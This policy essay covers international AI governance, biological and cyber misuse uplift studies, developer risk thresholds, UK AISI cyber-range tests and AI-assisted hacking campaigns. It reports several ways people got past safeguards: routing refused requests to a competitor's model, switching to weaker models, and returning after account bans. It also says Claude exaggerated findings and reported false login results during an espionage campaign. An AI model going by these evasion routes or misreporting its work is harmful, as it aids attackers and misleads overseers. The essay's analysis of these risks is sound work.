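It is also unclear who is proposing the global regulator that Kratsios rejects. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, saying that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions" while the UN provides places to cooperate. If Gill is right about the UN's ambitions, his position and Kratsios's are closer than their language suggests.

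The harder problem for Kratsios is that American decisions about AI affect other countries. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Foreign companies that depended on them had no formal say in the decision. Other countries can write their own rules, but if they rely on American models, they may need an international agreement to have much control over what happens to those models.

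### The fear of denial

The June shutdown is also relevant to an older suspicion, which Pakistan raised at the Security Council, that governments will use safety as a reason to withhold technology. Mythos is a concrete example. Anthropic shared the model with a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and with more than 40 other organisations. MP-IDSA accepts that a public release would have helped attackers. It objects that a private company decided who could use the model, with no law or treaty to hold it accountable, and chose mostly American partners. The US government then temporarily stopped Anthropic from adding members.

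*The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, an Indian opinion article, argues that pleading with Washington for access to Mythos would surrender India's digital sovereignty and do little for its defences. It cites Aisle, a security company that reproduced many of the publicised Mythos findings with smaller open-weight models, and a programmer who found several dozen flaws using an open model on a laptop. MP-IDSA describes such reproductions as less accurate than the original.

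These results strengthen the case for open models but also make them look more dangerous. If an open model running on a laptop can find serious flaws, restricting Mythos denies a tool to Indian banks without stopping a determined criminal. But the criminal can use the open model too, and nobody can revoke his access. Which consideration matters more depends largely on whether defenders or attackers make better use of the same tool.

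The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also warns that devoting money and attention to keeping advanced models from bad actors may leave less for improving the systems those actors attack.

### Defending the targets

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop that objection into a general theory. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong "downstream" of the model, at the places where an attacker has to act.

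Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no amount of training will stop a model from sometimes helping criminals, because the missing information is about the user and isn't in the request. Suppose a criminal wants to trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords. He uses AI to look through social media, choose targets and write convincing emails. No single request is malicious, and only the criminal sees how they combine to cause harm. A model has to write persuasive emails to be useful for marketing, so it will sometimes help a thief. Filters that catch suspicious emails, by contrast, work whether a person or an AI wrote them.

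Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology. A bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. These measures work whether a terrorist learned from AI or from books. They accept that the risk of biological weapons is real, but say AI doesn't make bioterrorism an "AI risk" any more than the internet made it an internet risk.

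They then argue against *nonproliferation*, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Nuclear nonproliferation could rely on enriched uranium being hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck because the techniques are widely known and training gets cheaper. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, estimates that restrictions can delay wide access to dangerous abilities by a few months at most. Enforcing a longer delay would take increasingly intrusive rules. Restrictions could also leave everyone dependent on a few models, so that one flaw would expose them all, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

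After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. This is a useful precedent for Narayanan and Kapoor, who take roughly the same position on AI, that prohibitions should depend on a person's intent rather than on the information itself.

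Phishing is the strongest example for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A request for help turning a pathogen into a weapon reveals much more about its purpose than a request for a persuasive email does. Some requests fall in between, such as those from the user whose work on weakening a pathogen got past Anthropic's filters, but refusing the clearly harmful ones still has value. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that training a model to refuse makes misuse harder for casual attackers.

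The journalist Derek Thompson raises a different objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in the later essay. He argues that AI systems develop abilities that surprise even their developers, so society might not have a defence ready when a dangerous one appears. He thinks this could justify stopping companies from releasing some products. They reply that resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, helps wherever the danger comes from. Their reply is more convincing for computer networks, which people can often restore from backups, than for epidemics.

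They also admit that governments have been poor at building resilience. Laws, budgets and cooperation between agencies take years, while a government can restrict a company with a single order. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk in the meantime, and accept that limiting access to advanced models may help in the short run. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

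Narayanan and Kapoor oppose binding coverage that restricts models, but they support international cooperation, early warning systems, requirements to report harmful incidents and transparency rules for developers. An agreement on screening DNA orders and sharing newly found software flaws, even a binding one, would fit their theory well. They agree with the human rights groups on priorities, arguing that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and lost jobs matter far more than catastrophes.

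### Who could least afford an attack

Supporters of work on misuse have a good reply to the development argument: poorer countries may suffer most from an attack. India's record with cyberattacks shows why, even though India is better equipped than most developing countries. The WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. According to MP-IDSA, the Indian systems it infected had outdated software or had not received the fix. The institute also blames old or unpatched systems for the AIIMS attack, and says a lack of resources has left power grids poorly protected despite official guidelines.

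A deliberate epidemic would probably also be worse for poorer countries with weak health services. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where health services were already weak. During the COVID pandemic, poorer countries waited far longer than rich ones for vaccines. Neither outbreak involved AI or terrorism, so they are not evidence of how likely a deliberate epidemic is.

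This reply doesn't quite defeat the argument for development, because a country can be badly exposed to a rare disaster and still do more good by spending its money on clinics. But some spending serves both purposes. A laboratory that can identify unusual diseases helps against cholera every year and would also help in a biological attack. This makes downstream defence attractive to poorer countries, as long as somebody helps to pay for it. Without that help, the burden would shift from developers, which include some of the world's richest companies, to targets such as hospitals that can't afford to update their computers.

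### Trading access for security

Governments needn't choose between access and security if they can negotiate both together. Older treaties contain this bargain. Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons have a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Under a similar AI agreement, a country might agree to require safeguards from its developers and to report serious misuse. In return, countries with frontier developers would give that country's banks and hospitals early access to new models for defence, along with test results and help with repairs.

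India's government prefers to talk about development, but India's request for Mythos was a request for more international cooperation on a dangerous model. That is close to half of this bargain. MP-IDSA's recommendations cover part of the other half. It urges countries in India's position to press together for transparent international norms on how developers test their systems, and to build the capacity to check developers' claims.

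The United States would be the most difficult party, because it would have to promise access that it now grants or withholds as it likes. Without that promise, a buyer has access only for as long as the seller wants to sell. Wider access also creates more chances for a leak. On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group got unauthorised access to Mythos through an outside contractor, even though few users had been approved. Access alone might also disappoint, since MP-IDSA expects such a model to report more serious flaws than understaffed Indian institutions could fix.

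Older bargains also have a mixed record, since members of the Biological Weapons Convention still argue over refused export licences. An AI agreement would need to specify which models a country could use, for how long and for what purposes. Amnesty International would care most about the purposes, since a model that searches a bank's software for flaws could also help a government break into its critics' phones.

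## How much AI adds to the biological threat from non-state groups

Safeguards on biological questions also hinder vaccine researchers and countries that want access to the best models. Whether the safeguards are justified despite this depends on how much AI adds to a danger that has been small so far. Few non-state groups have tried to use biological weapons, and most of them failed.

### Attacks before chatbots

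In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon, with bacteria that cause food poisoning. They hoped to keep other voters at home so that their own candidates would win a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The group had a nurse and a medical laboratory, and had bought its bacteria legally from a commercial supplier. It had the skill and materials for what it attempted, but the harm was limited because its leaders wanted to win an election.

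Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to kill large numbers of people, tried several times in the early 1990s to spread anthrax and a bacterial toxin in and around Tokyo. It had plenty of money, thousands of members and a head of biology who had studied virology at a leading university. Investigators have found no deaths from these attacks. The toxin apparently didn't work, and the anthrax was a vaccine strain that could hardly make anyone ill. The cult had textbook knowledge, but it lacked the right material and probably the hands-on skill. It had more success with chemical weapons, and in 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

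The subway attack was chemical, although James Lewis, writing for CEPA, counted it as biological. He left out the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters on his own. Ivins died before any trial, and a later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks investigators are still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next attack, according to an item in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

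If the FBI was right, the deadliest known biological attack by someone not acting for a government came from an expert with access to an excellent laboratory. In a smaller case in 1996, a hospital laboratory worker in Texas made 12 colleagues ill with bacteria that apparently came from the laboratory's own stock. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, recruited trained people to work on anthrax before 2001 but, as far as anyone knows, never produced a weapon. Aum and al-Qaeda seem to have found biological weapons hard to create, although Lewis calls them "easy to create, but hard to use".

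Few people want to make a biological weapon, even among those with the skill, and most of those who want to can't. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the biosecurity researcher David Manheim, who thinks the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will give skill to people who have so far had only the motive. If he is right, the historical record is a poor guide to the future, because it comes from a time when the skill was scarce.

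### A trial with 153 novices

The best test of Amodei's fear so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus, although the virus they worked with was harmless. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

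The researchers had decided in advance to compare how many people in each group finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result doesn't show that AI is useless to novices, because so few people finished that chance could easily hide a large effect. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices finish without AI, the share who finish with it could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17% within that range.

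The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, and they chose the size of the trial to detect a difference that big. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 600 people, four times as many, to have an 80% chance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a probability to each possible size of effect. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives roughly a one in seven chance that AI made no difference or reduced success. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance. Still, the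 result makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 made novices, say, five times as successful.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group succeeded. In growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was larger and statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session.

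The trial tested knowledge and hands-on skill, but participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, combine the steps into a complete project, make anything dangerous or work out how to spread it. Five people finished the core tasks with only the internet, which is worrying, but the tasks were simplified and somebody else had paid for the laboratory.

Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran the trial. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, which also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. These ties justify some caution about the trial's independence. But the researchers registered the main comparison in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, so a funder would have found it hard to influence the result.

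### Whether the novices or the models were at fault

People who used their chatbots more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and can't easily get from text. If so, better chatbots might not help much. The other explanation is that the chatbots were often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the chatbots would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

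In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They concluded that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Developers can correct a model's mistakes more easily than novices can learn practical lab skills, so the 2025 result may not hold for long.

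The reanalysis comes from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, not from the companies whose models it examines. It measures the quality of the models' advice, but novices with better advice might still spoil their experiments. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

Some SecureBio scientists think people rely too much on the tacit knowledge barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Aum's failures are evidence against this view, since the cult had a trained virologist and several years, although it also worked with the tools of the early 1990s.

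AI helps novices far more in tests on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Some of the researchers work for SecureBio and others for Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, so the study has some ties to the industry, although it isn't a developer's own report.

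One of SecureBio's tests covers how to fix failed virology experiments. Hindustan Times reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while novices with AI scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices may have had older models, which would explain part of the gap. They may also have asked poor questions or failed to recognise good answers. Either way, a model's own test score overstates what a novice can get out of it.

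The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably produce laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. The institute doesn't sell models, so this is one of the more independent results. But Hong's trial suggests that many people who have instructions still can't carry them out.

### The scientists in Anthropic's report

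These studies measure what people could do with AI, but developers can also see what some people try to do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used its Claude models for biological research that Anthropic found worrying. All the people involved were working scientists, and several had links to state programmes or institutions. The report describes no terrorists or lone novices, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

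In the first case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic's filter had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute. The research could make a virus more harmful. The platform's developers used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

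In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. The company judged that these gave mostly clerical help. In the third case, the research on weakening a virus, the filters didn't block the work, and the user had Opus 5, a much more capable model, draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The last two cases involved work on toxins, mostly for medical purposes. The filters let most of it through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

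Anthropic takes these cases as evidence that state-linked research with dual-use potential regularly gets around its controls, but not that an attack is imminent. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science.

Non-state groups could be trying to use AI this way without appearing in Anthropic's cases, which were the most notable it had found. A model will probably refuse a novice who openly asks for a weapon long before the novice produces anything notable. A more careful novice might use an open-weight model, where no developer would see the request. NTI mentions a Google report about a single user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon.

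Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's account, because the company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. It did so with good reason, since naming scientists who may be innocent could put them at risk. But Anthropic concludes that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to approved users, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it would be selling the access. The report is more believable where it embarrasses the company, as when Anthropic admits that a banned customer returned and that its filters missed things.

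### Developers' thresholds

Anthropic's safety thresholds also separate novices from experts. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. CB-1 roughly matches the danger that led the company to add safeguards in 2025, that a model could help people with little scientific training. In the June 2026 system card for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Anthropic judged that the models had not crossed CB-2. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

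A model can give such people significant help and still fall below the threshold, because the threshold is about help with inventing something new, not help with familiar work. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about today's models.

All of this is self-reported, and Anthropic both sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Adding safeguards as a precaution also doesn't show that a model increases the threat. Hong's trial tested models about as old as the ones to which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic added safeguards, and found only modest signs that they helped. The companies may still have been right to be careful, because the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the odds.

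### Novices, insiders and groups like Aum

Independent evidence suggests that the AI models of 2025 helped a lone novice modestly and that today's models probably help more. The novice would still need materials and somewhere to work. The United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire. These rules could help keep materials hard to obtain, however good chatbots become.

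An insider such as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case already has the knowledge, skill and materials. AI could save such a person time, but the checks an insider's employer makes on staff and pathogens probably matter more than a chatbot's refusal. Amodei worries that AI might also let experts cause more harm than they could before. Anthropic's comment about Mythos 5 and well-resourced actors gives that worry some support, though the company was assessing its own model.

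None of these studies tests a group like Aum, which falls between the novices Hong and colleagues studied and the professionals at established institutions in Anthropic's cases. Aum had money, time and one or two people with relevant training, and it failed partly through mistakes that a competent adviser might have spotted. AI would plausibly help such a group more than it would help a student with no laboratory experience. This is hard to test because such groups are rare and it would be difficult to recruit a realistic imitation of one for an experiment.

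Even modest help from AI could matter, because one successful attack might kill a great many people. In a made-up example, if ten groups try in a decade and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. If AI doubles each group's chance to 4%, the combined chance rises to about a third. The real chances could be far lower. AI might also lead more groups to try, an effect that no laboratory trial can measure.

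States are a separate problem. They have the longest record of using disease as a weapon, from a British commander's 1763 plot to infect Native Americans with smallpox, described in Transformer, to Japan's attacks on Chinese cities. The cases in Anthropic's report also involve people closer to governments than to terrorists, although Nathan Paxton of NTI warns that a state's intentions are hard to infer from the tools its scientists use. An agreement limited to non-state actors would cover few, if any, of the people in the report.

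A larger trial with current models would settle more than another company assessment. The AI institutes could run one together, but they would have to be quick. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, but the results came out in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models than any in the trial.

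## How much AI adds to the cyber threat from non-state groups

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability much faster than they can test whether it helps novices do laboratory work. They can let the model attack a copy of a company's network, count how often it gets in and start again the next day, without putting anyone in danger. Criminals break into networks every day, so investigators have plenty of recent attacks to study, while biosecurity researchers have a handful of cases from before chatbots existed.

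Even with this evidence, it is hard to say how much AI adds to the threat. The number of attacks is a poor guide to the harm, because one break-in may disrupt a company for an afternoon and another may close a hospital. Defenders also use the same models to find and fix flaws, so AI could help criminals a great deal and still leave some of their targets safer than before.

### What the British tests measured

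The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

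AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a simulation that no earlier model had completed, involving operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery.

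Both networks were easier targets than those of most well-run companies. They had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The models also started each attack inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length would grow about threefold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend. Only six of its tasks take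 an expert eight hours or more, and these two models solve nearly all of them, so AISI can no longer use the tasks to measure how good the models are. METR's separate work on software tasks implies a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder network that it had spent five months building. The network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

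This network was still easier to attack than it might sound. It ran automated protection software, but nobody responded to the attack. It lacked recent security updates, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since a bigger budget or a human guide might improve them. But a company with good security staff can't tell from it how likely an attack is to succeed.

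Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, makes much the same distinction. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. The results are still more worrying than a high score on a biology test, because a novice with a good laboratory protocol has to carry it out by hand, whereas a model that can complete a whole attack leaves a novice with little to do except choose the victim. The novice would still need a capable model without working safeguards.

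### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities under its own safety policy. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, made Astra the first OpenAI model rated Critical.

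A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its decision on automated tests and experts' assessments. Astra got a perfect score on one test, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore wrote a new test using 20 recently disclosed security flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the experts' assessments, it also broke through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

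Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The safeguards must cover both misuse by criminals and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI also initially limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI both set the threshold and judged that Astra had crossed it. AISI's results give that rating some independent support, since Astra solved Zero Energy and the model rated only High did not. OpenAI also has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that delayed its product, although a reputation for finding flaws could help it sell Astra to security companies.

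The safeguards are harder for outsiders to judge. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and account bans to stop those.

### Three recorded campaigns

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't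 work, so somebody had to check its results, which slowed the attackers down.

The 2025 report attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but in September 2026 Anthropic called it only a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) says independent researchers disputed the disclosure because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers. The attacker was probably a state, but the public cannot independently check the company's attribution.

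The breach of Mexican government agencies is better documented, because researchers recovered the attacker's records. Check Point Research says one attacker compromised nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker gave Claude 1,088 instructions, and the model carried out 5,317 commands, nearly five for each instruction. An OpenAI model analysed stolen data, and the attacker used the results to set Claude's next tasks. OpenAI says its tools refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, which is hard to reconcile with that account unless OpenAI meant other requests.

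Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the records presumably include companies, duplicates or people who have died. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems were affected. Gambit Security, which discovered the campaign, published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want publicity.

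Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Gambit's researchers don't believe a foreign government was involved, and Check Point Research classifies the breach as financially motivated crime. That is the most likely explanation, but the motive is partly a guess because Gambit couldn't tell what the attacker had done with the stolen identities.

The third campaign is the hardest to classify. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that targeted about 50 organisations around the world. The group took student data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It used teams of AI agents that kept working while their owners were away. In one month, the agents found more than a dozen possible, previously unreported flaws in network equipment.

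Anthropic calls this espionage and says some of what the group collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't name a government sponsor. Two members were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group scouted foreign governments but, according to Anthropic, concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims in China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence service. The members may have been contractors, students building a portfolio, or freelancers who hoped to sell what they found. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an operation run by Chinese undergraduates, a simpler picture of the group than Anthropic gives.

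In each case AI did work that would otherwise have taken more people or more time. But none of the cases has a comparison group, so nobody knows how far the Mexican attacker would have got without Claude. The known cases are also unrepresentative. Check Point Research found that every operation it documented came to light through the attacker's mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victim's defences. A careful criminal running an open-weight model would probably not appear in such records.

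### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

CFR's *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* reports that until 2025 most security professionals thought AI was improving defence faster than attack, and argues that this changed during that year. It cites a European estimate that by early 2025 AI-supported phishing made up more than 80% of the social engineering (tricking people into giving access) observed worldwide. The estimate shows that attackers have adopted AI, but not that they succeed more often.

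Defenders have two advantages. Software companies can use a model to search their own code before attackers do, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. At a cost of about $20,000, Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's model for approved security professionals found previously unknown flaws in the engine that powers Google Chrome, and that Google fixed them.

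Defenders also get the strongest models first. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Defenders therefore have a few months to prepare before anyone can download a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI does not know whether open-weight models will catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview, which made a big jump in cyber ability.

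Attackers have an advantage because many organisations are slow to install security patches. Check Point Research cites a flaw that attackers exploited within 12 hours of its announcement, although nobody had published a working exploit. Check Point considers this consistent with attackers using AI to develop an exploit from the announcement alone, which is plausible but unproven.

Suppose a bank installs a fix for a software flaw in six hours and a small hospital takes 21 days (these numbers are invented). If attackers need 14 days to exploit the flaw, the hospital is exposed for a week. If AI cuts that to 12 hours, the hospital is exposed for more than 20 days, while the bank is safe either way. AI can therefore make the hospital less safe even as it makes the bank safer by finding flaws before criminals do.

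Haigh advises dealing with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", and acknowledges that none of his recommendations are new. A hospital with two technicians has probably heard them before and still lacks the staff to follow them. AI safeguards can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July, and OpenAI expects Astra's to interrupt some legitimate security work. In the short run, large software companies and well-staffed organisations probably gain the most from AI, and attackers gain at the expense of those slow to update.

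### When criminals work for governments

Security researchers used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was responsible. Anthropic now writes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. Its September report describes espionage it links to the Russian state and criminals connected to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one of the criminal operations, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

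An attack that uses AI can also leave better evidence than an ordinary break-in. The Mexican attacker's instructions to Claude recorded what the person wanted, and Anthropic learned that one member of the Changsha group was looking for a job. A developer may therefore know more about an attacker than the victim's police do. This evidence is less useful when criminals use stolen accounts, as several in Anthropic's report did, because the activity appears to come from the account's real owner.

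Even a full record of an attack may not show whether the attacker counts as a non-state actor, because governments hire criminals and private companies. In 2017 the United States charged two officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, with paying criminal hackers who broke into Yahoo. Prosecutors said one of the hackers also used his access for personal profit. In 2025 US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, and said the company sometimes hacked on government orders and sometimes on its own initiative, then tried to sell the results to Chinese security agencies. If the Changsha students worked that way, they could have stolen the data as private hackers and sold it to the state a week later.

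Other governments leave criminals alone, without paying them, as long as they attack only foreigners. Many ransomware gangs have operated from Russia for years while avoiding Russian victims. In January 2022 the FSB arrested members of one gang, REvil, and said it had acted at the request of the United States. The arrests suggest that Russia could have moved against the gang earlier. Cooperation between the two countries broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine in February.

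### What an agreement on non-state actors would cover

Of the three campaigns, only the Mexican breach would fall fairly clearly within an agreement limited to non-state actors. GTG-1002 would fall outside it if Anthropic is right that a state sponsored the campaign, and governments could argue for years about whether the agreement covered the Changsha group. If the victim first had to prove that no state was involved, the agreement would rarely apply in time to help.

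A good argument for concentrating on non-state actors is that AI may change the threat from criminals more than the threat from states, even if states remain capable of greater damage. A government's hacking unit could already find unknown flaws and run long campaigns, so AI mostly saves it time and staff. A lone criminal often couldn't do these things without AI.

A narrow agreement could also make it more burdensome for governments to deny involvement in an attack, if it required each government to investigate people on its territory who use AI for hacking. A government that blamed private criminals would then owe the victim an investigation. If it arrested nobody, other governments could object without proving who had paid the hackers. The UN cybercrime convention would support this approach once it takes effect.

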